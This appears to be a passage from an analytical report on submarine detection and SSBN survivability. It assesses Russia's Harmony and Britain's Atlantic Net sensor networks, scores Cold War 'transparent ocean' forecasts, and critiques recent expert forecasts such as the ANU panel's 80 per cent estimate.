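The evidence for Russia's network, called Harmony, is more concrete because journalists obtained purchase records. ICIJ's *Russia secretly acquired Western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet* reports that a company in Cyprus bought more than $50 million of equipment between 2013 and 2024, including sonars, hundreds of miles of fibre-optic cable and an underwater drone that can dive to about 3,000 metres. The network's exact location is classified, but the reporters inferred an arc of sensors from Murmansk past Novaya Zemlya to Franz Josef Land. They based this on the movements of three survey ships, according to Naval News' *Russia’s Harmony Network*.

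Harmony probably watches several patches of sea along the arc on the map, with gaps between them, unless Russia has laid many more arrays than the few reported. Stefanick cites a report that Russia laid its second fixed sonar system of one type in 2016, with the far end 160 kilometres from the coast, and planned at least four. Four cables of that length would total 640 kilometres, or 400 miles, which fits ICIJ's "hundreds of miles". But the arc is very roughly 2,000 kilometres long, so four arrays could cover it only if each could detect a submarine up to 250 kilometres away. That range is implausible against a quiet American submarine.

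Naval News points out that the arc lies inside the Barents Sea instead of across its entrance. A line across the entrance would run from North Cape to Svalbard, both controlled by Norway. Harmony can therefore give Russia little warning of an approaching submarine, but it can help Russia locate one that has arrived, send aircraft after it and move its own SSBNs out of the way. The Center for Maritime Strategy says the network lets Russian SSBNs sail to and from port with minimal risk of detection. That seems too strong, because nobody outside Russia has measured the network's detection range. Naval News also doubts that Russia can get enough Western spare parts to maintain the network, and finds no sign of a similar one in the Pacific.

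Britain's Atlantic Net is the newest of the three and was not yet operating in late 2026. On 10 November the government announced £90 million for drones, sensors and AI systems (Ministry of Defence, *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables*, 2026). *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a private company, Ocean Infinity, will help develop and operate the network, which should give British warships and attack submarines earlier warning. Atlantic Net is the first phase of a larger programme, Atlantic Bastion, which is also meant to help protect Britain's own SSBNs. The minister responsible expects the network to be operational in 2027, and *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months* (Allison, 2026) reports a similar forecast from the head of the navy.

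The gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Scotland add up to roughly 1,100 kilometres. A single line across them would take 55 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres, or 550 with a range of 1 kilometre. Atlantic Net could plausibly help to monitor such a line, but it could not make the whole North Atlantic transparent.

### Why coastal sensors may protect SSBNs

All three governments want to find intruders near waters that matter to them. Stefanick argues that such sensors will protect SSBNs sooner than they threaten them. A country defending waters near home can run cables to shore, recharge drones at docking stations and use active sonar without worrying about who hears it. Its aircraft can follow up contacts, and most of China's likely bastions are within a three-hour flight of Chinese territory. A foreign attack submarine has to stay hidden, so it relies mainly on passive sonar, with little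 help.

His model of two competing random searches shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, 30 sensors with a 1-kilometre range gave the defender a three-in-four chance of detecting an attack submarine before it found the SSBN.

In his scenario, ten American attack submarines search for five SSBNs, with two searching each patrol area of 600,000 square kilometres. Without opposition, they have a 77 per cent chance of finding all five in 180 days. The same sensors would ruin this search if the defender put 30 in each area, 150 in all, and any attack submarine they detected had to give up.

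1. The sensors in each area have a combined sweep width of 60 kilometres, so an attack submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour runs into one every 1,000 hours on average, or about 42 days.
2. As in the earlier example, it has a one-in-four chance of finding the SSBN first.
3. With two attack submarines in the area, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (3/4)², or 44 per cent.
4. The chance of finding all five SSBNs is 0.44 to the fifth power, or less than 2 per cent, however long the search lasts.

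The result depends on the defender being able to act on its detections. If only half of its detections forced an attack submarine to leave, the chance of finding all five would rise to about 11 per cent. Russia could well struggle to act on detections. Stefanick cites a warning that it is short of good patrol aircraft, and its main type dates from the 1960s.

A range of 1 kilometre may also be optimistic against an American boat. The public noise estimates used earlier imply a range nearer 180 metres, so the defender would need about 830 sensors instead of 150. That is still a modest number, but sensors with such a short range work only in shallow water. In the deep South China Sea, China would have to use active sonar or much larger arrays.

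Decoys add to the delay. Suppose three decoys patrol each area and sound just like the SSBN. An attack submarine will then meet three decoys, on average, before it finds the SSBN. If it can dismiss each in six hours, it loses less than a day out of several months. If it follows each one for the six days that Russia's Surrogat drone could last at 5 knots, it loses 18 days, and the decoys may lead it past more sensors. A decoy can also be a real submarine. The CIA speculated in the 1980s that China might use its Han-class attack submarines to draw Soviet hunters away from its first SSBN, which shared many of their design features.

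Mines could make the search even more dangerous. China and Russia have large stocks of them, and the defender could switch a minefield on and off by remote control in shallow water near a port.

The attacker can use many of the same tools. Stefanick cites a 2023 study in which Bryan Clark and Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute urge the US Navy to send decoys, jammers and drones into bastions to help its attack submarines. An attacker could also cut the cables or destroy the shore stations. But drones and jammers have to travel thousands of kilometres and then survive among enemy ships and aircraft, while the defender can replace a lost sensor from a nearby port. Stefanick's conclusion is convincing for a long war but weaker for a surprise attack by submarines that had trailed their targets from port and so would not have to search for them.

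### Boats that have to pass a watched exit

The defender loses much of this advantage if its SSBNs have to leave home waters, because the other side may have sensors in the strait. According to a Chinese article that Martinson summarises, American ships, aircraft and undersea systems closely monitor China's ports and straits and can cut its submarines off from important sea lanes. Further from China, according to the article, the United States uses fixed seabed sensors and keeps surveillance ships where sound carries best.

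A barrier that detected 94 per cent of crossings would have a better than 70 per cent chance of detecting all five SSBNs if five left in a crisis. An attack submarine would still have to find each one. The defender could send decoys through with them, jam the sensors, or wait until its forces had destroyed some of the network. Stefanick thinks a few boats might get out this way after a period of conventional war. The exits are therefore most dangerous to SSBNs in peacetime and early in a crisis, while the sensors and their links to shore still work.

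Whether a submarine has to leave its home waters depends mainly on the range of its missiles. The Pentagon judged in 2024 that China had probably put its longer-range JL-3 missile on its SSBNs. Estimates of its range run from 9,000 to 10,000 kilometres, and at 10,000 it can reach much of the western United States from the South China Sea or the Bohai Gulf. A missile with a still longer range could let Chinese submarines threaten the whole country without passing a foreign sensor, which could improve their chances of survival more than a quieter propeller would.

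### How exposed each country's boats are

**United States.** American SSBNs are the least exposed. Their missiles fly about 10,000 kilometres, so they can patrol more than 65 million square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. The Pacific boats leave through the Strait of Juan de Fuca, which is about 20 kilometres wide. Two sensors with a range of 5 kilometres could watch it, but the United States and Canada control the shores, so an adversary would have to plant the sensors and keep them hidden.

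**Russia.** The Arctic boats can reach American targets from the Barents Sea and have little reason to leave. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025) describes patrols in the Arctic and the North Atlantic, typically protected by the Northern Fleet. Boats can also hide under the ice, as one Borei-class SSBN did for two months in 2016. But the edge of the Barents and Kara Seas is 2,400 kilometres long, and Russia would need 240 sensors with a range of 5 kilometres to monitor all of it for intruders. The boats on the Kamchatka Peninsula are probably more exposed. They sail straight into the open Pacific, and to reach the shelter of the Sea of Okhotsk they have to travel about 850 kilometres south and then pass between the Kuril Islands.

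**China.** Most Chinese SSBNs sail from Hainan, so a barrier in the Miyako Strait would not normally affect them. They have to cross about 500 kilometres of busy water to reach the deeper parts of the South China Sea, which takes more than two days at 5 knots. An attack submarine probably has its best chance of starting to trail them during this crossing. Moving to the Bohai Gulf instead would mean two weeks in crowded shipping lanes, including the Taiwan Strait. China's boats are more exposed than Russia's Arctic ones, though the JL-3 missile and the coastal sensors are reducing the difference.

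British submarines carry the same missile as American ones and can hide in the same ocean. They are most vulnerable when they leave Scotland through the Firth of Clyde. Because patrols last 150 to 200 days, a boat sets out only about twice a year, which gives an attacker few chances to start trailing it. But one success would expose for months the only British boat at sea, so Britain has more reason than most countries to watch its own approaches.

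**France.** French boats leave Brest for the open Atlantic through a channel less than 2 kilometres wide, which the French navy can guard closely. Their missiles have a range of roughly 9,000 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from most of the North Atlantic. As with Britain, the danger is that very few boats may be at sea when someone finds one.

India's submarines are the most limited by the range of their missiles. Their 700-kilometre missile cannot reach China's main cities from the Indian Ocean. Its 3,500-kilometre replacement could reach Beijing, but only from the north-eastern corner of the Bay of Bengal, which covers roughly 200,000 square kilometres. About 640 sensors, each with a range of 10 kilometres, could cover that corner, but China would have to lay and maintain them far from home, in waters that India can patrol from its own coast.

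## Checking the record of Cold War predictions

Strategists have worried about transparent oceans for almost as long as missile submarines have been at sea. Mendenhall (2018) writes in *Fluid Foundations* that US Navy and Pentagon officials were seriously concerned in the 1960s about a Soviet "breakthrough" in anti-submarine warfare. Later forecasts often named a technology and sometimes a date, so they can be checked against what happened.

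### Forecasts from the 1960s to the 1980s

The early official view was that submarines would stay hidden. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned STRAT-X, a study of which nuclear forces could survive a Soviet first strike between 1975 and 1985. Only two of its 124 proposals were sea-based, but one eventually became the Trident missile system. According to Mendenhall, the basic reason for choosing it was that the Navy and its oceanographers expected the sea to stay opaque.

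By the early 1970s some specialists were coming to believe that better anti-submarine technology could erode the deterrent. *The Future of the Submarine-based Deterrent*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, calls this an "emerging belief". Kosta Tsipis, Anne Cahn and Bernard Feld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a project on it. Tsipis did not think the deterrent had been eroded yet. SIPRI's *Tactical and Strategic Antisubmarine Warfare* (1974), which he wrote with Randall Forsberg, judged missile submarines "virtually immune" to a concerted attack, though it warned that navies could turn some of their growing forces against these submarines.

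Joel Wit's *Advances in Antisubmarine Warfare* (Scientific American, 1981) was about the danger to Soviet submarines. Wit thought improving American antisubmarine forces were becoming an important factor in the strategic balance and could play a major role in future arms talks.

Warnings about American submarines became more frequent in the early 1980s. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, warned in December 1982 that they could be in danger by the 1990s. Stephen Gilbert and Loren Thompson argued in the Wall Street Journal in 1983 that the Soviet Union would be unable to resist having several of its own submarines trail each American one.

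Fossedal (1985) collected the boldest forecasts in *The U.S. Submarine Fleet*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Fossedal accepted that sound was unlikely to expose the whole fleet at once, and recommended the physicist Richard Garwin's 1983 article "Will Strategic Submarines Be Vulnerable?" as a summary of the difficulties. He worried instead about satellite radar. He quoted the physicist Robert Jastrow, who said it was a question of "when, not if" radar would make American submarines more visible, and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who expected submarines to become visible possibly by 1990 and probably by 1995.

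### The satellite radar scare

The scare began with the radar satellite Seasat, which failed in 1978 after about 100 days in orbit. The 1999 Deseret News article *U.S. Loses Hold on Sub-Spotting Technique* reports that Seasat's images showed narrow lines left by passing ships and submarines, and that the military blocked the release of some of the images.

Those narrow lines were puzzling because a ship in deep water should leave a V-shaped wake about 39 degrees wide at any speed, but some of the wakes in the images were much narrower. According to Babcock (1986), in *Soviets Reportedly Step Up Research to Detect U.S. Subs*, even a group of leading scientists who did secret work for the Pentagon had no satisfactory explanation. *Soviet oceanographic synthetic aperture radar (SAR) research*, a review of the Soviet work, points out that if the models could not explain a surface ship's wake,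 it was hard to trust their prediction that a submarine would leave no visible trace.

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was investing heavily in anti-submarine research. American analysts identified 13 Soviet institutes doing important work in the field and found that some of the scientists had moved there from work on laser weapons. Fossedal reports that the Soviets used radar on aircraft and on the Salyut 7 space station to track their own Delta-class ballistic-missile submarines at a depth of about 90 metres.

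The arrest of the Walker spy ring in 1985 added to the alarm. Its members, who included serving and former US Navy men, had allegedly passed secrets to Moscow for up to 20 years. Fossedal feared that the secrets included the past positions of American submarines, which Soviet scientists could have used to check whether their radar images showed anything at those positions.

American agencies disagreed about how well the Soviets could find submarines. Woodward and Babcock (1985), in *CIA Studies Sub Vulnerability*, describe a 1984 report by Air Force staff at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Based on messages from Soviet patrol aircraft, the report concluded that the Soviets could find some submarines. The agency later withdrew it, according to one source because the messages turned out to be a deliberate deception, and according to another because of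 intense pressure from the Navy. Fossedal appears to use the same report as evidence of Soviet success but does not mention the withdrawal.

Both services had money at stake. The Air Force wanted Congress to pay for the MX, a new land-based missile, which was easier to justify if submarines were vulnerable. The Navy was defending its own programme and supplied much of the data that other agencies used to assess it. Admiral Kinnaird McKee, the head of naval nuclear propulsion, told a House subcommittee in 1985 that "the ocean turns transparent every year at budget time". Defense One (2020) makes the same complaint about today's supporters of land-based missiles.

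In 1984 Congress, wanting an independent answer, secretly gave the CIA at least $10 million for a study under Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. A working group of 60 people examined whether radar in space could detect the small changes that a submerged submarine makes to the sea surface. They could not rule it out, because too much of the science was uncertain. Some of those involved complained that the study depended on Navy staff and contractors, and at least three researchers objected that a draft played down the uncertainties. When Babcock's article appeared in September 1986, the chairman of the National Intelligence Council sent it to colleagues and asked whether they should be concerned.

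Fossedal thought he could answer the usual objection that radar would produce too many false alarms. He wrote that with ten false alarms for every real submarine, the Soviets would need about 300 warheads instead of 60 to destroy the 15 to 20 boats at sea. The correct figure is 660, since there would be eleven targets for each real boat, but that was still a small part of a Soviet arsenal he put at 13,000 or more. The main weakness in his argument is the assumption of only ten false alarms per submarine. At one false contact per 10,000 square kilometres, the rate used earlier for radar satellites, 10 million square kilometres of ocean would contain 1,000 false contacts, and attacking them all with three or four warheads each would take 3,000 to 4,000 warheads.

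The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and nothing made public since shows that it could find American SSBNs by radar. But the Pentagon still treated the technique as sensitive. In 1998 it got the government to limit the sharpness of images from commercial radar satellites, and in 1999 officials disclosed that an American scientist had given radar secrets to China in 1997.

According to Deseret News, experts believed that the radar could reveal submarines hundreds of feet down, though the method was hard to use even after years of study. An SSBN may well patrol at such depths, so depth alone would not protect it. But it is unclear from the article whether the submarines were moving as slowly as an SSBN on patrol.

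### How the forecasts turned out

Two forecasts from the end of the period were sceptical. In 1986 a Navy spokesman said there was "no realistic possibility" that the Soviets would deploy a system in the 1990s that seriously threatened American SSBNs on patrol. Stefanick (1988) was more careful in *The nonacoustic detection of submarines*. He judged from public sources that a breakthrough did not appear imminent, but added that basic questions about detecting underwater motion remained unanswered.

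| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome on public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| STRAT-X, commissioned 1966: submarines stay hidden | 1975–85 | Right for American boats |
| SIPRI, 1974: missile submarines "virtually immune" | None | Right for American boats, too confident about Soviet ones |
| Scientific American, 1981: American anti-submarine forces matter more to the strategic balance | None | Right about the forces, but no US–Soviet arms treaty limited them |
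| Brown, 1982: American boats in danger | 1990s | No sign of it |
| Gilbert and Thompson, 1983: Soviets trail each American boat | None | No sign of it |
| Wood, quoted in 1985: submarines become visible | 1990 to 1995 | Wrong |
| Jastrow, quoted in 1985: radar makes submarines more visible | None | No sign of it, but no date by which it fails |
| US Navy, 1986: no significant Soviet threat | End of the 1990s | Right |
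| Stefanick, 1988: no imminent breakthrough | None | Right |

The sceptics' predictions about American boats were clearly more accurate. Wood's forecast didn't get a completely fair test, though, because the Soviet Union dissolved four years before his later date, and Soviet research might have succeeded with more time and money. The Navy was also right, but the CIA's group found that the science didn't justify the Navy's degree of confidence. Stefanick's forecast was the best of the set because he distinguished what was likely to happen soon from what nobody yet knew.

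Jastrow's forecast can never be proven wrong, because a breakthrough could still come later. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, calls the Cold War worry "transparent oceans anxiety" and says it is partly unfalsifiable for this reason.

### Transparent to one side only

A breakthrough in submarine detection did happen during the Cold War, but it exposed the Soviet fleet. *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare (Cote 2000), traces it to the seabed arrays that the US Navy developed in the 1950s to listen for submarines' tones. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine crossing the line between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, more than 6,000 kilometres away.

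American boats were loud at first too. In 1961 the US Navy's arrays tracked USS George Washington, its first SSBN, across the Atlantic. If the Soviet Union had owned those arrays, the American deterrent would have been at serious risk within a year of its first patrol. The Navy used the arrays to identify which machines made its boats detectable, then made those machines quieter. Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the Navy, told Congress in 1965 that the technology involved no secrets and that the Soviets could eventually do the same.

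Geography added to the American advantage, because Soviet boats had to pass through straits and gaps that the United States and its allies could watch. At a hearing in 1964, Congressman Robert Sikes objected that if submarines could be countered so well, America's own missile submarines would be in jeopardy. Rear Admiral E. B. Hooper replied that it was "not a symmetrical situation".

There were exceptions on both sides. Five Soviet submarines sailed for the Caribbean during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the US Navy did not detect them until they met the ships enforcing the blockade. Several of Woodward and Babcock's sources said that the Soviets had occasionally located an American submarine on patrol. These isolated finds did not threaten the American fleet, which had completed more than 2,200 patrols by 1984, without any technological surprise according to the Navy.

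American planners expected their advantage to be short-lived and prepared in the 1960s for much quieter Soviet submarines, but the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear boats did not arrive until the mid-1980s. In March 1989 The Christian Science Monitor's *Stealthy Soviet Subs Have US Detection Experts Scurrying* reported a congressional warning that these boats posed a major technological challenge. By then, Soviet Delta-class SSBNs already carried missiles with a range of about 4,000 miles, so the submarines no longer had to cross the American barriers to reach their targets.

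Outsiders such as SIPRI had little way of knowing in 1974 how exposed Soviet submarines already were. Russ Mason, who helped develop the air-dropped version of the new listening system, recalled that for years even insiders did not really believe its range. Engineers had expected to detect submarines a few thousand yards away, but they detected them at tens of miles, and occasionally hundreds.

### How much the record says about the future

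The United States has had SSBNs at sea since 1960, and in the 66 years since, there has been no public sign that anyone could find them all. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of an event in the next n years, after N years without one, is n/(N + n + 1). That gives 1 in 68 for next year and 20 in 87, or 23 per cent, for the next 20 years.

The rule assumes that before 1960 every yearly chance from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible, which is hard to defend. It also assumes that the chance stays the same every year. Without the first assumption, the record only rules out high yearly chances. If the chance of a breakthrough were 4.4 per cent a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of none in 66 years, and about a 60 per cent chance of one in the next 20. The record is therefore good evidence against expecting a breakthrough next year, but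 weak evidence about whether one will happen by 2050.

The failed forecasts add little to the sample, because Wood, Jastrow and Fossedal were all reacting to the same radar research and their errors count as little more than one. Including the Soviet fleet affects the record more, because it was one of the two large SSBN fleets of the Cold War and was badly exposed for years.

Secrecy also hides part of the record. The American government kept secret for 45 years a 1972 intelligence report on how the Soviets might track submarines, including by their chemical and radioactive trails (GeoGarage, 2017). A 2000s success in tracking submarines could easily still be secret.

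Some of the warnings may have failed partly because the Navy acted on them, so a failed forecast does not always mean that the forecaster misunderstood the technology. The Strategist, citing Cote, notes that late Cold War detection methods contributed directly to the countermeasures that kept American SSBNs safe.

### Whether computing makes this time different

Those who expect transparency reply that the cause of the old failures is gone. Bryan Clark, the former submariner, argues in The Strategist that scientists have understood most non-acoustic methods for decades, but computers were too slow to run the detailed ocean models needed to detect the small changes a quiet submarine causes. He says computers can now run such models in real time. If he is right, the failures of the 1980s are weak evidence about what will be possible in the 2030s.

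Mendenhall adds that more states are now trying, with stronger incentives, and that decades of safety have made people complacent. More attempts should raise the odds of a breakthrough. If they doubled a yearly chance of 1.5 per cent, the chance of a breakthrough within 20 years would rise from about a quarter to nearly a half. But a senior American intelligence official called the Soviet effort of the 1980s "massive", so today's efforts may not be twice as large.

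Some of the arguments for a new era in submarine detection date from the Cold War. *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, warns of emerging techniques that do not rely on a submarine's noise. In 1985 Fossedal had already listed detection by lasers, heat, magnetism and chemical traces, and he too expected computers to help, by working out patrol patterns from stolen reports.

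James Clay Moltz of the US Naval Postgraduate School made a more specific forecast in 2012. He wrote that autonomous tracking technologies would probably be widely available within 20 years (by 2032) and would improve the prospects of hunting American submarines. Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship launched in 2016, has reportedly tracked a diesel-electric submarine from 3.2 kilometres away, but following a submarine at that distance is much easier than finding an SSBN in an ocean.

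The best precedent for Clark's argument is the American breakthrough of the 1950s, which came largely from better processing of sounds that submarines were already making. But those submarines were loud, and designers later removed the sounds that had made them detectable. For computing to have the same effect now, today's quietest submarines would have to leave a trace that is strong enough to recover and that their designers cannot remove.

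## Comparing expert forecasts since 2015

Clark's argument about computing is one of at least 14 forecasts and official judgements published since 2015. Most have no deadline, or one in the 2030s or later, so it is too early to score them like the Cold War forecasts. But comparing what each forecaster predicted and how is still useful, because some who seem to disagree were answering different questions.

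### The forecasts side by side

Clark set out his case in *The Emerging Era in Undersea Warfare* (2015), a CSBA study, where he also argued that quieting submarines further was becoming harder. He still held this view in *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024), which describes quieting as close to its physical limits and to the limit of what navies can afford.

David Hambling, who wrote the New Scientist article on China's magnetic sensor, made a similar case for drones in *The Inescapable Net* (2016). He wrote it for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a nuclear disarmament think tank. Sebastian Brixey-Williams, also of BASIC, surveyed possible "game-changers" in submarine detection in 2020.

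Two other works cover nuclear forces in general. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces of all kinds easier to destroy. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, considered what states could do if their second-strike forces became vulnerable. CISSM's *Sensibility about Sensing* (2024), a University of Maryland policy brief on quantum sensors, cites the two together.

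Some experts doubted from the start that the oceans would become transparent. Owen Cote, the historian of Cold War anti-submarine warfare, argued in 2019 that American SSBNs would remain secure. The same year, the naval historian Norman Friedman concluded that the SSBN was "likely to become less vulnerable in the future".

The table also includes the Australian National University (ANU) study by Bradbury and colleagues, and several forecasts from 2022 onwards.

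| Forecast | Claim | Horizon | Stated confidence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2015 | New sensors and computing erode stealth | No fixed date | No probability | Technology trends |
| Hambling, 2016 | Cheap drones expose submarines | No fixed date | No probability | Survey of drones and sensors |
| Lieber and Press, 2017 | Nuclear forces of all kinds become easier to destroy | Already under way | No probability | History and models of attacks |
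| Cote, 2019 | American SSBNs stay secure | No fixed date | No probability | History and acoustics |
| Friedman, 2019 | SSBNs become less vulnerable | Towards the 2030s | "Likely" | Naval analysis |
| Bradbury and colleagues, 2020 | Oceans become transparent | 2050s | 80 per cent | Panel judgements combined by software |
| Brixey-Williams, 2020 | Some new methods could change detection | No fixed date | No probability | Survey of technologies |
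| Gottemoeller, 2021 | Second-strike forces could become vulnerable | No fixed date | Conditional | Policy analysis |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | SSBNs are the most survivable US nuclear force | Present | No probability | Official judgement |
| Baker, 2024 | Drones will track American SSBNs | No fixed date | A matter of when | Technology trends |
| Stefanick, 2025 | American, Russian and Chinese SSBNs can still retaliate | 20 years and beyond | "Likely" | Models of search and tracking |
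| Stupples, in Asia Times | Oceans become transparent | Mid-2030s | "Could" | Technology trends |
| Sanchez, 2026 | No new threat to SSBNs | Coming decades | Threat "highly unlikely" | Rough physical calculations |
| Jones and Victor for Brookings, 2026 | Physics keeps the seas far from transparent | "For now" | No probability | Analysis of physical limits |

Only the ANU study gives a numerical probability.

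### How the ANU panel reached 80 per cent

In May 2019, Bradbury and eight colleagues met four other specialists at a two-day workshop to consider whether science and technology would make the oceans transparent by the 2050s. They chose that date because the next generation of ballistic-missile submarines will enter service from the 2030s. They accepted that nobody can forecast science in detail more than about a decade ahead, so they judged broad fields instead of particular devices.

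1. They chose ten issues, such as batteries, underwater communication and new sensors, and gave each two possible outcomes. Batteries, for example, either would or would not be able to power a dense network of sensors. Every outcome started at 50 per cent.
2. They judged how strongly one outcome would support another. If underwater communication became good enough, they thought it 75 per cent likely that drones would be good enough for the network. They generally gave 90 per cent to fields that had advanced quickly, such as computing, and 75 per cent to fields that had advanced steadily.
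3. They drew opinions on the outcomes from 16 publications and rated the reliability of each publication. Peer-reviewed papers mostly got 95 per cent, and think-tank reports and magazine articles 85.
4. A program called Intelfuze combined all these numbers.

The panel thought the oceans were 90 per cent likely to become transparent if a state could integrate the whole network, and also 90 per cent likely if better knowledge of ocean geography made sensing more effective. If counter-detection became good enough for submarines to avoid detection, the panel thought it 75 per cent likely that the oceans would not become transparent.

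| Case | Chance that the oceans become transparent | Panel's wording | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issues included | 80% | Likely | 79% |
| No advantage from geography | 71% | Somewhat likely | 70% |
| No progress in counter-detection | 88% | Very likely | 77% |
| Neither | 83% | Likely | 65% |

The "certainty" column comes from subjective logic, the system behind Intelfuze, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed. An opinion in this system divides a total of 1 into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). The probability is then

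P = b + a × u,

where a is the starting probability. If Intelfuze's certainty is 1 − u, the main result has an uncertainty of 0.21. The starting probability of 0.5 therefore contributes about 0.105, and belief the other 0.695.

Most of the 80 per cent therefore comes from the panel's judgements about technology. Lowering the final question's starting probability from 50 to 10 per cent would reduce the result only to about 72 per cent. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, where evidence multiplies the odds, the same change would reduce it to about 31 per cent. The long record of safe American patrols is a reason to start below 50 per cent, so the choice of method greatly affects the result.

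### What is wrong with the 80 per cent

The ANU study's evidence is much less independent than one would expect from 16 publications. Clark's 2015 study supports opinions on eight of the ten issues and is the only source on batteries. Hambling's study supports opinions on five, and a BASIC conference report that Brixey-Williams co-wrote supports one. Together, these three publications account for 14 of the 29 opinions. Bradbury and colleagues also thank Clark for helpful discussions. The ANU study is therefore only partly independent of Clark's forecast. If he was too optimistic about sensing in general, his error entered the model through eight of the opinions.

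The opinions about detection are also very one-sided. Of the 26 opinions on the nine issues that favour detection, 23 are "very likely" and three are "somewhat likely". Some also go far beyond their sources. For example, the panel gave a 95 per cent reliability rating to a peer-reviewed paper about finding sharks from traces of their DNA in seawater, and concluded from it that new sensors will very likely detect the next generation of quiet submarines. The paper may be weak evidence about submarines even if it is entirely right about sharks.

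None of the 13 participants is listed as working for a navy or a sonar laboratory. Their fields included marine science, engineering and nuclear physics, which suits a study of unfamiliar sensors. They also consulted Clark and a retired British rear admiral, but a panel of sonar engineers might have given different numbers. One author worked for the company behind Intelfuze.

A further problem is that a network covering an ocean needs good enough sensors, drones, batteries, communication, computing, ocean models and integration, and a serious failure in any one could ruin it. If each has a 90 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. Progress in one field probably goes with progress in others, so the true figure would be higher, up to 90 per cent if they all succeed or fail together. But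 the panel's main tables give only the chance of a working network if, say, its drones are good enough. They omit the chance of a working network if the drones are not good enough, which should be close to zero.

The finding on counter-detection is the weakest part. The panel concluded that progress in hiding submarines would only lower the chance of transparency from "very likely" to "likely", and contrasted this with the Cold War, when Western navies made their boats less detectable by orders of magnitude. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Cold War figure describes how much quieter the boats became, while the panel's is an 8-point change in the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A hundredfold reduction in noise could change that probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on the sensors.

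The result also follows largely from the structure of the ANU model. Computing, batteries and drones all help the searcher in it, but none of them helps the submarine, and counter-detection is a single issue that no other technology improves. Stefanick argues that the same technologies will protect SSBNs more than they threaten them. The model could not have produced that result with this structure.

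The panel defines a transparent ocean as one that sensors can observe in enough detail to detect large, unusual objects such as submarines. The definition does not specify how many submarines must be detected, how often, or with how many false alarms. Detection is only one of the six steps needed to destroy a submarine. The 80 per cent is therefore not the chance of finding any given submarine, or the chance that a disarming strike would work.

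Bradbury and colleagues published their inputs, which lets readers find these problems, and they warn against treating the numbers as precise. They also consider chemical, biological and particle sensors, which most sceptics leave out. But the 80 per cent figure mainly reflects how optimistic the panel and its sources were about sensing technology, so it is weak evidence that anyone will be able to hold a fleet at risk in the 2050s.

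### How Sanchez tested five technologies

Sanchez's *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, the abstract of a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a survey of the technologies that people who fear transparency cite most often. Sanchez, a nuclear engineer by training, started from particular sensors and asked what limits each one. He made order-of-magnitude estimates, which aim to be right to within a factor of about ten, precise enough to reject an idea that falls short by a factor of a thousand.

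| Technology | Sanchez's finding |
|---|---|
| Quantum sensors | Do not address what currently limits detection |
| Advanced acoustic sensors | Do not address what currently limits detection |
| Sensors in space | Would need advances far beyond what seems plausible |
| Lidar | Would need advances far beyond what seems plausible |
| AI applied to passive sonar | The most promising, but the gains look evolutionary |

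The measurements and estimates in the earlier sections mostly support Sanchez. Background noise already limits magnetic detectors more than their sensitivity does, and a more sensitive underwater microphone would also pick up more of the sea's noise. Lidar falls far short of detecting a submarine at a depth of 500 metres but much less short at 100, so Sanchez's argument depends on SSBNs staying deep.

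AI passes Sanchez's test because it addresses a real bottleneck, separating a submarine's sound from everything else in the recording. He calls the gains "evolutionary" because the programs described in the unclassified literature have so far shown only modest improvements.

In the most favourable case in the section on machine learning, the number of sensors fell by a factor of about 15. For a boat audible at 10 kilometres, that would cut the minimum for 10 million square kilometres from 32,000 sensors to about 2,100, which would be a major change. For a boat audible at 1 kilometre, the minimum would fall from 3.2 million to about 210,000, which is still impractical. "Evolutionary" is therefore a fair description for the quietest boats but may be too mild for noisier ones.

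Evolutionary gains can also add up. If processing improved by 3 dB a decade for three decades while submarines and the sea stayed the same, the attacker would need only an eighth as many sensors. Sanchez's conclusion therefore depends partly on how long "the coming decades" are and on whether submarine designers keep up.

His method has two other limits. First, navies may have better programs than the unclassified literature describes, though they would still face the same noise. Second, the five technologies in his seminar abstract are all ways of sensing or processing. The abstract mentions drones as one reason people worry, but not as a technology he tested. An analyst like Baker, who expects large numbers of drones to make the oceans transparent, could accept all five findings and still disagree with him.

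According to a summary of the article by Harvard's Belfer Center, Sanchez also concludes that SSBN forces that are "currently survivable" face no meaningful near-term threat. This clearly covers American boats in the open ocean, but it is less reassuring for a navy whose boats an adversary can already follow from port.

### Other recent sceptics and pessimists

Stefanick argues that the United States, Russia and China will be able to keep "some level" of survivable second-strike forces at sea for 20 years. His forecast would hold even if an adversary could find several submarines, as long as others escaped. He does not assess Britain, France or India.

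Jones and Victor focus on communication. According to the summary of their study in *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs", networks that link many sensors and weapons, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Jones told O'Connor that physics limits an underwater drone's range and speed and how much data it can exchange at a distance. This challenges the ANU panel's view that progress in underwater communication would very likely be sufficient, a view the panel drew from all four of its sources on the subject. Jones and Victor have the stronger case for small sensors that send data by sound, but their argument applies less to cabled arrays near a coast.

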